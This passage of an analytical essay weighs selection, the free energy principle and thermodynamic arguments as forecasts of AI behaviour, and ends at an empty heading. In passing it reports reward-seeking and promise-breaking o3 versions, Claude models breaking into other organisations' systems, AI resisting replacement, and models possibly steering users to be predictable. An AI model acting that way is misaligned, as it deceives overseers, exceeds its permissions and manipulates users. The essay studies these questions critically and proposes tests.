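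Saying that Olmo had too little training would be a weak defence of the general claim unless someone specified how much was enough. A better study would first check that Olmo recalls the implanted beliefs, then vary the amount and variety of its training separately and measure the gap at several stages. If the gap stayed near zero even after long and varied training with exploitable rewards, that would be strong evidence against the prediction about variety.

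### Rewarding good behaviour

Selection can also favour traits that developers want. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built a set of realistic conversations to test and train traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Each conversation put the trait under pressure, for example through competing incentives, and covered an area such as health, education or law. OpenAI added a small amount of this material to a realistic reinforcement learning process and tested the resulting model on more than 50 separate measures of alignment and beneficial behaviour. It did better on over 80% of them than a model trained with the same computing power but without the material.

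This shows that training on good behaviour in some situations can improve behaviour in others. It is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning inevitably makes models worse. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on many of these tests if it had learned that graders reward honesty. Researchers could apply the method from the o3 study to OpenAI's model, teaching one copy that graders now reward dishonesty. If that copy stayed honest, the model's honesty would be much less likely to depend on reward.

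### From one model to a population

The training experiments support part of Hendrycks's argument. The arithmetic models learned to follow wrong suggestions, which shows that selection on an imperfect measure can spread a trait nobody wanted. The same could happen with the bookkeeping assistants whose buyers counted only reported mistakes. But people choose the measure used in training, and OpenAI's results suggest that changing it can spread better traits.

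The experiments provide much less support for the claim that selection favours selfishness. Training makes rewarded answers more common until the developers stop the run, whereas in a market whole products compete for customers. A trait that helps a model earn reward may reduce its sales. The versions of o3 that broke their promises had not yet had safety training, so they are also poor evidence about which traits remain at release.

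Reward-seeking can even work against selfishness in Hendrycks's sense. If a reward-seeker believed its grader would reward it for handing over to a replacement, it would have reason to hand over, even though its own information would then stop spreading. An AI system that had evolved to spread its information would resist being replaced.

The two kinds of selection could still reinforce each other. If companies lose customers to a more flattering rival, they may start rewarding flattery in training, and their next models will flatter more. To test this, researchers would need to know how companies change their rewards after losing customers and how the models then change. Companies can measure both for their own models, but outsiders usually see only the finished models.

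## The free energy principle

Selection needs a population, or at least a range of possible answers, in which some variants become more common, whereas Friston intends the free energy principle to cover any single thing that keeps its form for a while. As *On Bayesian mechanics* recounts, he first presented it as a theory of the brain. He and his colleagues have since extended it to everything with a lasting boundary, including rocks, and some of them use it to forecast the future of AI.

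### Surprise and free energy

In this literature, surprise measures how improbable an observation is under some model. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the observation. Developers use the same quantity as the penalty when they pre-train a language model.

The model here is a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations. Suppose a woman in bed hears a noise from the kitchen. Her cat is in there on a quarter of nights. She expects a noise with a probability of 90% if the cat is there and 10% if it isn't. Her model therefore gives a noise a probability of

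0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3,

and the surprise is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The cat accounts for 0.225 of that 0.3, so she should now be 75% sure that it is in the kitchen.

She may not reach that belief, so variational free energy has two parts:

free energy = model error + surprise

*F* = Σ *q*(*w*) ln [*q*(*w*) ÷ *p*(*w*|*x*)] − ln *p*(*x*).

Here *x* is the observation and *w* is a possible hidden cause. The system gives that cause probability *q*(*w*), while the correct probability under its model is *p*(*w*|*x*). The model error is zero if the two match and positive otherwise.

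| Her belief that the cat is in the kitchen | Model error | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (she ignores the noise) | 0.55 | 1.20 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 75% | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

She can remove the model error by changing her mind, but that doesn't reduce the surprise. She has to act to avoid more surprise. If she carries the cat into the bedroom, the kitchen will probably be quiet, and silence has a surprise of only 0.36.

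Surprise is easy to calculate with two possible causes, but a brain would have to add up an enormous number of them. Free energy is easier to calculate because it can be written in a form that doesn't require the correct answer. *Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) gives it as the distance between the new belief and the old one, plus a penalty for how badly the new belief explains the observation. For a belief of 75%, these are 0.55 and 0.65, which again add up to 1.20. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

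Free energy here is a statistical quantity, not a form of energy. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, traces the mathematics to the physicist Richard Feynman, who used it in 1972 to approximate difficult calculations about physical systems. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers adapted it for purely statistical use, and Friston built on their version.

### From lasting to inferring

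The principle applies to things with a particular kind of boundary, called a Markov blanket. The inside and the outside influence each other only through this boundary. Friston and colleagues give the example of a person's skin. Air temperature directly affects the skin but not the internal organs. If you know the state of the blanket, you learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

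A moored boat with a lamp hanging in its closed cabin is a simple illustration. The wind tilts the hull, which changes the angle between the lamp and the cabin wall. The hull is the blanket, the lamp is inside and the wind is outside. The derivation in Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, then goes roughly like this:

1. A thing that lasts keeps returning to certain characteristic states. The boat is usually close to upright.
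2. Random disturbances push it out of those states, so something must on average bring it back towards probable states, which are by definition unsurprising. The boat's keel rights it after each gust.
3. Each state of the blanket goes with an average state inside and an average state outside. A steep tilt of the hull goes with a large lamp angle and, usually, a strong wind.
4. The average state inside can therefore serve as an estimate of the state outside. A passenger could mark wind speeds on the cabin wall and read them off the lamp.
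5. If we call this estimate a belief, the return to unsurprising states has the same mathematical form as reducing variational free energy.

None of these steps requires the lamp to have beliefs about the weather, so the description only treats the lamp as if it had them. Friston and his co-authors acknowledge that the principle assumes little, and call it "(almost) tautological". They start from the assumption that a thing exists and work out what it must then do, whereas many biological theories are about what things must do in order to exist.

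### Three layers under one name

Writers often use "free energy principle" to mean three different things. The principle itself is the mathematical statement that any system meeting certain conditions can be described as reducing its free energy.

Active inference is a method for modelling or building agents. The modeller writes down a generative model that includes the agent's preferences, and the agent picks the action with the lowest expected free energy:

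expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the distance between the situation the agent expects after an action and the one it prefers. Ambiguity is how uninformative its observations are likely to be. Turning on the light in a dark room, for example, reduces ambiguity.

Suppose the woman still thinks it 75% likely that the cat is in the kitchen. She wants it elsewhere, which the modeller expresses by giving "cat in kitchen" a preferred probability of 10%. The risk of staying in bed is then about 1.19, while the risk of fetching the cat is zero if doing so would lower the probability to 10%. The ambiguity is 0.33 either way, since a noise is equally informative in both cases, so she gets up. If she had wanted the cat in the kitchen, with a preferred probability of 90%, the risk would have been 0.09 for staying in bed and 1.76 for fetching the cat. The formula works equally well for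 opposite goals, and the modeller has to supply the goal.

The remaining layer consists of specific theories about what neurons do, such as predictive coding, which holds that brain cells pass on the difference between the input they predicted and the input they received. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference does not specify how a particular system carries it out. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that the principle is also independent of the older idea that the brain perceives by testing hypotheses, so evidence against that idea would not count against the principle.

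Even the step from the principle to active inference is disputed. The principle concerns beliefs about the present, whereas an agent needs beliefs about the future and a reason to act on them. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, an essay defending the approach, calls the usual justification for this step unconvincing and suggests treating active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it.

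### True, false or neither

Friston accepts that the principle is unfalsifiable as a mathematical statement. He and his co-authors compare it to the principle of least action, which a physicist can use to simulate the flight of a particular ball, though it doesn't explain how to throw one. In their view, a researcher who commits to a specific generative model for a specific creature has a falsifiable theory.

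Andrews thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether the free energy principle is true. Andrews regards it as a mathematical structure that describes nothing in the world until somebody says what its symbols stand for. The same is true of the equations that Alfred Lotka published for chemical reactions in 1910. Vito Volterra used equivalent ones in 1926 to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. Andrews warns against mistaking features of the mathematics for features of the world.

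Other critics accuse Friston and his colleagues of making that mistake when they describe physical things as inferring. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that some parts of the world behave like maps, and that the principle is a map of those parts. They count anything that statistically estimates something else as representing it, so they can say without confusion that a system models its surroundings. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it leaves the word "model" meaning very little, since by their standard the cabin lamp models the wind. Concluding that a system understands, plans or cares about its surroundings requires further evidence.

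The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the principle is true of living things by definition, so we can learn nothing from it beyond that definition. He argues that an organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn about its surroundings, yet the principle would still apply to it, so the principle cannot imply that organisms learn. He also considers a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool ones when it is hot. We could say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true, but Byrnes finds it simpler to say that the lizard finds comfort rewarding. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers that researchers should test which description better predicts the lizard's behaviour. That is the right way to compare active inference with reinforcement learning, but neither result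 would refute the free energy principle.

A harsher attack, *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025), calls the principle fundamentally unscientific, on the grounds that its supporters interpret every outcome as evidence for it and relabel ordinary feedback control as active inference. Feedback control can be described that way. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* does so for the PID controller, a standard feedback device found in many cruise control systems. This account is a useful unification, rather than a new name for an old device, only if it helps engineers build better controllers.

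Some unfalsifiable principles, such as least action, are valuable, and others, such as the invented Principle of Prime Action, are not. But the success of least action doesn't show that the free energy principle is valuable. Radomski and Dołęga point out that least action, in its standard form, applies to systems whose total energy stays constant, whereas organisms constantly lose energy to their surroundings. So if the free energy principle applies to organisms, it is only analogous to least action, not equivalent to it, and has to be judged by its own results. Its main result so far is active inference, and it is less clear which established fields it has made easier to understand.

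### Which systems meet the conditions

The derivation holds only under certain conditions, and whether a real system meets them is an empirical question. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl and colleagues found that three of the six steps in an argument Friston published in 2013 do not follow in general, so the argument does not show that the inside of a system encodes beliefs about the outside. They also found that Friston's papers used two different conditions for a Markov blanket, neither of which implies the other.

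Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations were correct but that none of them "confound" the principle. Biehl and colleagues themselves noted that later versions make a different claim, that the belief is encoded by the most likely state of the inside rather than by its state at each moment. In the boat example, the lamp's typical angle for a given tilt would encode the belief, rather than its angle halfway through a swing. Their main criticism does not apply to that claim. The exchange therefore corrected an early proof but did not refute a later, more limited one.

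Other objections concern the blanket itself. A candle flame's edge moves and its matter is constantly replaced, as happens more slowly in an animal. Many systems also seem to have several blankets, so a researcher has to choose between them. A person, for example, has one around each cell and another at the skin. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that these difficulties arise mostly from treating blankets as fixed, and proposes a method that lets them move.

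That may solve the problem of the flame, but with AI we again have to choose which "thing" persists. It could be a single conversation, a trained model, a group of agents or the company that runs them. Each has a different boundary and different characteristic states, so a forecaster who says that "the AI" will act to preserve itself must first say which one they mean.

Some critics have argued that many interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work suggesting that the probability of a system containing a blanket approaches 100% as its number of variables grows. But that result includes "soft" blankets, which let some influence leak through. It also makes the principle less informative, because if nearly every complicated system contains a blanket, having one does not distinguish a mind from a weather system.

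The derivation also assumes a steady state, in which the probabilities of a thing's states stay constant. No organism meets this condition exactly, since all organisms age and die. Friston and his co-authors require it only while the thing exists, and have developed another version based on a system's whole path through its possible states. Astronomers can treat a planet as a single point because they know how small the resulting error is. To apply the free energy principle to a brain or an AI system, researchers similarly need to know how wrong the conclusion can be when the conditions hold only approximately.

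### Rat neurons in a dish

The best-known test of these ideas concerns the lowest layer, what neurons do. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, grew brain cells from rat embryos on a plate with 64 electrodes. They delivered electrical pulses through 32 of the electrodes, based on two hidden signals that switched on and off at random. Half of these 32 electrodes followed the first signal 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the two signals is like separating two voices at a noisy party.

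Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. Isomura and colleagues used data from the first ten sessions to predict how the connections between neurons would change in the other ninety. The error stayed below 4%, and they could predict more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session. Drugs disrupted the learning whether they made the cells more excitable or less. The computer model failed in the same way when they built in a mistaken assumption that the signals would usually be on, or usually off.

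Isomura and colleagues made these predictions with a standard model of a simple neural network, in which learning reduces a quantity called a cost function. The predictions could easily have been wrong, so their success is good evidence for this model of the neurons over rival learning rules. But Isomura and colleagues had shown mathematically that the cost function is equivalent to variational free energy under a particular generative model. "The neurons reduce this cost function" and "the neurons reduce their free energy" therefore predict the same data, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the predictions had failed, Friston could have kept the free energy principle and tried another model.

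Isomura and colleagues accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, and that describing data in its terms is not enough to validate it. But their experiment weakens the claim in *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* that work on the principle has never produced a new, testable prediction.

The neurons also could not affect the pulses they received, so the experiment tested perception and learning but not action. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* cites a 2022 experiment called DishBrain, in which cultured neurons did receive feedback on their actions in a simulated game of Pong and showed apparent learning within five minutes. Ideas from active inference inspired the design, but the essay concedes that it should be possible to explain the result without them.

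### From every persisting thing to one kind of AI

Friston and colleagues start from the claim that anything that persists gathers evidence for a model of its world, and they define intelligence as the capacity to do this. They recommend that engineers build AI that has explicit beliefs, measures its own uncertainty and acts to reduce it. They expect the most advanced AI to be a network of many smaller intelligences, including people.

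The first claim is the principle and the second is a definition. The other two depend on the further assumptions that the best way to engineer intelligence is to copy how nature organises it, and that networks of small systems will outperform large single ones. Friston and colleagues support these assumptions with examples such as slime moulds and schools of fish. The principle supports neither, because it also covers things without curiosity, such as rocks, and the AI designs they want to improve on. They cite a proof that all standard neural networks minimise free energy.

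They also hope that systems which share a model of the world will understand and cooperate with one another, but acknowledge that engineers would have to avoid relationships like that between predator and prey. Wolves persist by eating deer, and the free energy principle describes both animals equally well, so the principle gives no reason to expect that AI will cooperate with people rather than prey on them.

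Unlike most forecasts from general principles, this one includes a timetable. The January 2024 version of the paper gives one year for a stage it equates with artificial general intelligence, two years for AI that can take its users' perspective, and eight years for a shared superintelligence. The first two periods have passed, and the leading AI systems are still language models that developers train by prediction and reinforcement learning. If these models can already take a user's perspective, as a defender might argue, developers achieved this without designing them around active inference, which counts against the claim that AI needs it.

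### Are language models agents?

Several writers use active inference to argue that language models lack something essential. Pezzulo's *Generating meaning* (2024) argues that living things test their models by intervening in the world, and that genuine understanding requires this. *The Missing Reward* (2025) describes a "grounded-agency gap", meaning that current AI cannot form, evaluate and adapt its own objectives. It proposes to close the gap by using a language model as the world model inside an active inference system. Macrine's *Beyond the Engine* (2026) says the defining challenge is to build systems with real autonomous agency, not just sophisticated outputs.

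Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, start from the same theory and conclude that language models are already unusual active inference agents. They treat a model's training text as its sensory input and its outputs as its actions, because people read the outputs, follow their advice and post them online. In 2023 models mainly lacked a fast connection between the two, since developers trained a new model only about once a year and the effects of the old model's actions mostly did not feed into that training.

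*The two conceptions of Active Inference* helps explain how both readings are possible. Some writers use "active inference" to mean a design that engineers can choose to build, and others use it to mean a theory of what makes anything an agent. Ordinary language models are not built to that design, but the theory may still describe them.

The claim that such models are not genuine agents also needs a definition of agency that makes it testable. If agency means pursuing a goal through many steps and adjusting to obstacles, the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems had a good deal of it. Language models lack agency by definition if it requires having a body to keep alive, but we can't infer anything from that about what they will do.

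The two camps also draw different conclusions about safety. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes a system that states its beliefs in ordinary language, so that people can inspect them, and has safety constraints built into its preferences. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as the connection between a model's actions and its training tightens, the model could develop a drive to change the world to match its predictions.

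Wen's conclusion holds only if the system acts on the beliefs it writes down and somebody has chosen its preferences well. Active inference guarantees neither, as the cat example shows. *The Missing Reward* suggests that minimising free energy could remove the need for developers to keep designing rewards. But Friston and colleagues treat one form of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference in which the agent strongly prefers reward and has hardly any other preferences. So a developer who switches to active inference still has to decide what the agent should prefer, and can get it wrong.

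### Comparisons between systems

Since the principle fits every design, comparing designs can test only the added claims. The table lists some comparisons that would test them.

| Added claim | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit beliefs give more reliable confidence | Both designs put probabilities on their answers to the same new questions | The conventional system's probabilities are at least as accurate |
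| Active inference needs less data and energy | Researchers measure the examples and electricity each design needs to reach the same score | There is no saving |
| Networks of small systems do better than one large system | Both have the same total computing power | The single system does at least as well |
| Understanding requires action | One copy of a system explores a simulated world while another only watches the recording | The watcher solves new problems equally well |
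| Active inference is safer | Both designs get the same mistaken goal and the same chances to do harm | They do equal harm |

For the first comparison, researchers could score systems by their average surprise. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One always claims to be 90% sure, and its average surprise is 0.76. The other always claims to be 70% sure and scores 0.61, which is better because its confidence matches its accuracy.

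An active inference agent has to be compared with a strong rival. If it explores a maze better than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the reason may be that it seeks information, and developers can reward the ordinary agent for doing that too. The experiment supports active inference only if the active inference agent still does better once the other agent has this reward.

Testing Kulveit and colleagues' forecast requires a different experiment. Researchers could retrain one copy of a language model every night on its own conversations, and another copy on conversations that a different model had with similar people. If the forecast is right, the first copy should gradually steer its users towards replies that are easier to predict. Researchers should measure how predictable the replies are with a separate model that they don't retrain, because the first copy would get better at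 predicting its users' replies even if it didn't influence them.

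## Thermodynamics and the growth of order

In thermodynamics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. It is a physical quantity measured in joules, unlike Friston's variational free energy. A charged torch battery has plenty of it. Once the battery is flat, all its energy still exists, but it has slightly warmed the surrounding air and walls and can no longer light the torch.

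The second law of thermodynamics explains this loss. It concerns entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can observe of a system. A tray of 100 coins has only one arrangement in which every coin shows heads, but about 10²⁹ with exactly 50 heads. Shaking a tray of heads will produce a mixture, and more shaking almost certainly won't turn the mixture back into all heads. In the same way, the total entropy of a large isolated system practically never falls. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy (*F* = *E* − *TS*), and at a constant temperature the most work a system can do equals the fall in its free energy.

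### What the second law allows

An open system, which exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, can become more orderly if the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the system loses. To freeze a kilogram of water at 0°C, a freezer has to remove 334 kilojoules of heat, which lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. To raise the entropy of a 20°C kitchen by at least that much, the freezer must release at least 358 kilojoules of heat into it. Electricity has to supply the difference, so the freezer uses at least 24 kilojoules of it.

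The second law therefore sets a minimum on the electricity needed to make the ice, but it doesn't explain why there is a freezer in the kitchen. Likewise, plants offset the order they build by turning sunlight into heat, but bare rock turns sunlight into heat too, so the law permits a forest and a desert equally. Growth can also be temporary. England (2013) remarks in *Statistical physics of self-replication* that bacteria in a sealed container of broth will have starved and fallen apart by the time the container reaches equilibrium.

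### England's limit on self-replication

The ordinary second law requires only that total entropy does not fall. England derived a stricter requirement for processes that seldom run backwards, such as one bacterium becoming two. His argument has three steps:

1. The laws of motion work equally well in reverse. If molecules follow some path and release heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, that path is exp(*Q*/*kT*) times as probable as the same path run backwards. (Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *kT* is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling.)
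2. An observer sorts the microscopic arrangements into groups, such as "one bacterium in the broth" and "two bacteria in the broth".
3. Averaging over all the paths between two groups gives

heat ÷ *kT* + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(forward probability ÷ reverse probability),

with entropy in units of *k*.

If a change is as likely to go backwards as forwards, the right-hand side is zero and only the ordinary second law remains. A change that is a million times more likely to go forwards than backwards must produce at least 13.8 units of entropy. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's underlying relation using deterministic mechanics, so the relation does not depend on the random dynamics he assumed. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some people consider a generalised second law unnecessary because the traditional accounting of entropy flows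 already covers open systems.

If each member of a population copies itself at rate *g* and each copy reverts to its ingredients at rate *δ*, the right-hand side becomes ln(*g*/*δ*). England applied this to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down. Each copying reaction has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole (a fixed number of molecules), and the measured figure is about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so the same reaction with DNA would have to release 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply.

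England needed the probability that one of two *E. coli* bacteria turns back into food within 20 minutes, the time a normal division takes. Nobody has ever seen this happen, so he used an event he was confident is more likely, in which all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in a cell, the links in its proteins, break by themselves. A single bond lasts about 600 years. Leaving aside a smaller correction for internal entropy, the minimum heat released is about 42 *kT* per bond. A fast-growing bacterium releases 220 *kT* per bond, less than six times the minimum.

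England's result sets a lower limit on dissipation, the release of energy as heat. It does not predict that dissipation will rise. A replicator that releases more heat could in principle grow faster, but other obstacles may prevent it. England pointed out that the limit might allow *E. coli* to grow much faster while releasing the same amount of heat. The limit is also lower for less durable replicators, so selection could favour a less durable one that releases less heat.

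Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general method but argues that it puts no useful limit on real growth and decay. In England's derivation, decay means that a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Real bacteria decay by a separate process, which doesn't turn them back into sugar and oxygen and need not have any fixed relation to the heat of replication. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about one in 2,000 per generation, into the formula, the minimum entropy production was 7.6 units, whereas England estimated that a dividing cell produces about 330 billion.

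The RNA example has a different problem. England assumed that the copying reaction runs backwards more slowly than RNA breaks down in water. Kolchinsky cites experiments in which a high concentration of one by-product made the copying reaction run backwards in about a minute per unit of RNA. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) adds that a living organism gives off heat through its metabolism even when it isn't reproducing, so a model of replication alone may not account for its heat.

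### Dissipative adaptation

England's later work makes a bolder claim. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014, in print 2016), Perunov, Marsland and England ask which of two outcomes a driven system is more likely to reach. A system is driven when an outside force keeps doing work on it, as a parent does when pushing a child on a swing.

A swing absorbs much more energy when the pushes match its natural rhythm. Similarly, some arrangements of the same molecules absorb more energy than others from the same driving force. That energy can carry the molecules over barriers they would rarely cross by random jostling. If they then release it as heat, they may be unable to return to their earlier arrangement. Matter could therefore collect in arrangements that formed by absorbing and releasing a lot of energy, even if nothing in the system can copy itself.

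For two outcomes A and B, the equation is roughly

ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = disorder + ease of return + average heat − fluctuations.

Each term is the difference between A and B:

- Disorder: an outcome is more likely if more microscopic arrangements belong to it.
- Ease of return: an outcome is more likely if the system could easily go back from it, because low barriers speed up movement in both directions.
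- Average heat: an outcome is more likely if the system releases more heat on the way there.
- Fluctuations: an outcome is less likely if that heat varies a lot from one path to another.

Popular accounts tend to keep only the average heat, but Perunov and colleagues' simplest example shows why the other terms matter. A particle sits in the middle hollow of three in a row, with equal barriers on either side. An outside force moves the left hollow and barrier up and down together. The particle's hops to the left happen mostly when that barrier is low. The left hollow is low at the same moment, so the particle drops into it and releases heat. The climb back is always the same height, because the hollow and barrier move together.

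Suppose both barriers are 10 *kT* high, and the force moves the left hollow and barrier up and down by 5 *kT*. Over a full cycle, the particle hops left 27 times as often as right. The average heat contributes 4.5 to the exponent, the fluctuations subtract 1.2, and the other two terms are zero. The total is 3.3, and e³·³ is about 27.

Now suppose the left barrier is 4 *kT* higher than before throughout the cycle. A hop to the left still releases the same amount of heat, but the return term is now −4. The total is −0.7, so the particle hops left only half as often as right, even though hops to the right release no heat.

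We can calculate every term for one particle and three hollows. For a complicated system, the return term depends on the rates of all possible transitions, and Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knew those rates might as well simulate the whole system. They also stress that we can't predict the likely outcome by maximising average heat alone, since much of the heat in a driven system can come from cycles that return it to its starting state.

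In his 2015 article on dissipative adaptation, England added that a structure with a history of absorbing energy may stop absorbing it. He wrote that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". Sand on a vibrating metal plate is another example. The grains bounce around until they reach the lines where the plate hardly moves, then stay there and absorb almost no energy.

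### Shaken particles and random chemistry

England's group looked for the effect in simulations. In *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated a chemical mixture with randomly connected reactions, in which strong driving was available only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over long periods, the mixture tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of that driving. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* simulated particles that could react with one another while a periodic force acted on them. The particles formed structures that resonated at the frequency of the force, and the extra energy these structures absorbed helped to stabilise them. Perunov and colleagues also mention a laboratory experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under light of different colours and came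 to resonate with that light.

The drive could instead have shaken the particles into a state that absorbed little energy, like the sand, so these results are good evidence that the heat term can dominate in some mixtures. They don't test the equation itself, because simulated particles that follow the standard laws of random motion satisfy it automatically. To learn how often the heat term dominates, researchers would need to simulate many kinds of mixture, including ones where nobody expects resonance.

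### When more dissipation makes things worse

Living things depend on dissipation, but more dissipation does not always make them work better. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, give counterexamples from three models. The first is a model of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and uses the molecule ATP as fuel. When they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, the motor dissipated more, but its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. In the second model, a chemical clock ran most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. The third, a model of how senses adapt to a stimulus, showed no general link between dissipation and accuracy.

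Baiesi and Maes explain that dissipation reflects how strongly a process favours one direction over the other. Performance also depends on how readily the system moves in either direction, and a stronger drive can make it move less readily. They illustrate this with a formula for a particle pushed by a force along a line full of obstacles. In one version, raising the force from 1 to 5 units increases dissipation from 0.63 to 0.99 but reduces the particle's net progress from 0.63 to 0.20.

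We can't tell whether a system works well from how much it dissipates. *The thermodynamic efficiency of the Lorenz system* (2022) reports that efficiency in this system, originally a simplified model of convection, tended to rise with entropy production but could change abruptly at certain thresholds. *Nonequilibrium calcium dynamics optimizes the energetic efficiency of mitochondrial metabolism* (2023) models mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's ATP. In that model, efficiency could differ at the same rate of dissipation, and overstimulation only increased dissipation.

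### Is there a law of maximum entropy production?

Some scientists have proposed more sweeping laws. According to the principle of maximum entropy production, a system with several possible steady states will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest. *The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) summarises Howard Odum's maximum power principle as the claim that selection should favour systems that increase overall energy flow.

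A simple circuit contradicts the first principle if we take it literally. Suppose a current of 3 amperes splits between two wires at the same temperature, with resistances of 1 ohm and 2 ohms. The first wire carries 2 amperes and the second carries 1, which produces 4 + 2 = 6 watts of heat. If the second wire carried the whole current, it would produce 18 watts. The actual split produces the least heat possible, in line with Ilya Prigogine's principle of *minimum* entropy production for systems near equilibrium.

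Defenders of the maximum principle can add a constraint that excludes the 18-watt option, but then much of the prediction comes from the constraint, not the principle. Baiesi and Maes note that both the minimum and maximum principles generally hold only close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces driving them. Many processes in living cells fall outside that range.

### Causal entropic forces

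In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a link between entropy and intelligent behaviour. They imagined a "causal entropic force" that pushes a system towards states with the widest variety of possible futures over a chosen period. Suppose a counter moves one square left or right each turn along a row of five. Over two turns it can take four paths from the middle square but only two from an end square, so the force would push it towards the middle. In their simulations, such a force balanced a pole on a moving cart, although nobody had specified this as a goal.

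This resembles the argument of Turner and colleagues that agents tend to keep their options open, and it may be a useful way to program a machine. But as a law of nature it lacks a mechanism, since grains of dust in a box do not look ahead and gather in the middle. The physicist Hilbert Kappen also objected that the force is zero if time passes in discrete steps and the noise is the same everywhere. In the simulations, a computer calculates the possible futures and a programmer chooses how far ahead it calculates. Their success shows that keeping options open is a good rule for balancing poles, but it does not show that entropy produces intelligence.

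### From molecules to economies

At the molecular scale, this physics makes testable predictions. If a replicator's heat, internal entropy, copying rate and true rate of reversal violated England's inequality, one of the assumptions behind the inequality would be wrong. Dissipative adaptation predicts resonance in particular mixtures, which researchers can check for.

To apply the same equation to an economy, someone would have to define two outcomes, such as a country with a large AI industry and one without. They would then have to estimate how likely the country was to return from each outcome to its starting point, and how much heat it would release on every likely path. Nobody has made such measurements. The simulations and experiments involve molecules, particles and nanorods, which, unlike people, can't change their behaviour in response to a forecast.

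The general limits apply to computers, but they are too weak to predict much about AI. England describes his result as closely related to Landauer's limit on the heat from erasing information. Under that limit, overwriting a terabyte of data, enough to hold a large AI model, must release at least 23 billionths of a joule at room temperature. Real drives use billions of times as much energy, so the limit does not restrict how models spread.

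Heat is also a poor guide to what a computer achieves. A processor processing random numbers at full load can release as much heat as one running an AI model, and chip buyers want less heat per calculation. Growth in AI's total electricity use would not be evidence for dissipative adaptation, because ordinary demand for AI would explain it at least as well.

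## The accelerationist argument from physics

England worked on molecules and bacteria, but effective accelerationists use his hypothesis to argue about economies and AI policy. Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out the argument in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who founded Extropic, a company developing energy-efficient chips for AI. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

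1. Physics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Evolution is a case of this, because living things that copy themselves use up more free energy.
3. Intelligence is a faster case, because it helps living things to find resources.
4. Capitalism is another case. Companies and states compete like organisms, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilisation.
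5. Physics therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
6. Variety and free competition speed up this adaptation, while central control slows it down.
7. People should therefore speed the process up and avoid regulating it heavily.

Verdon and Bayeslord credit the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence to the British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing founded accelerationism. In the 1990s Land described capital as something like a machine intelligence assembling itself, and he saw little future in it for people. Verdon and Bayeslord added the thermodynamics and are much more optimistic about the outcome.

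The movement still describes itself in terms of physics. The description of the podcast episode *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis 2025) mentions e/acc's "thermodynamic roots". Verdon restated the argument in 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu. He now starts from the claim that every system tries to persist and has to become smarter to predict its surroundings. He calls progress "inevitable" and ties it to the second law of thermodynamics.

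### Energy and usefulness

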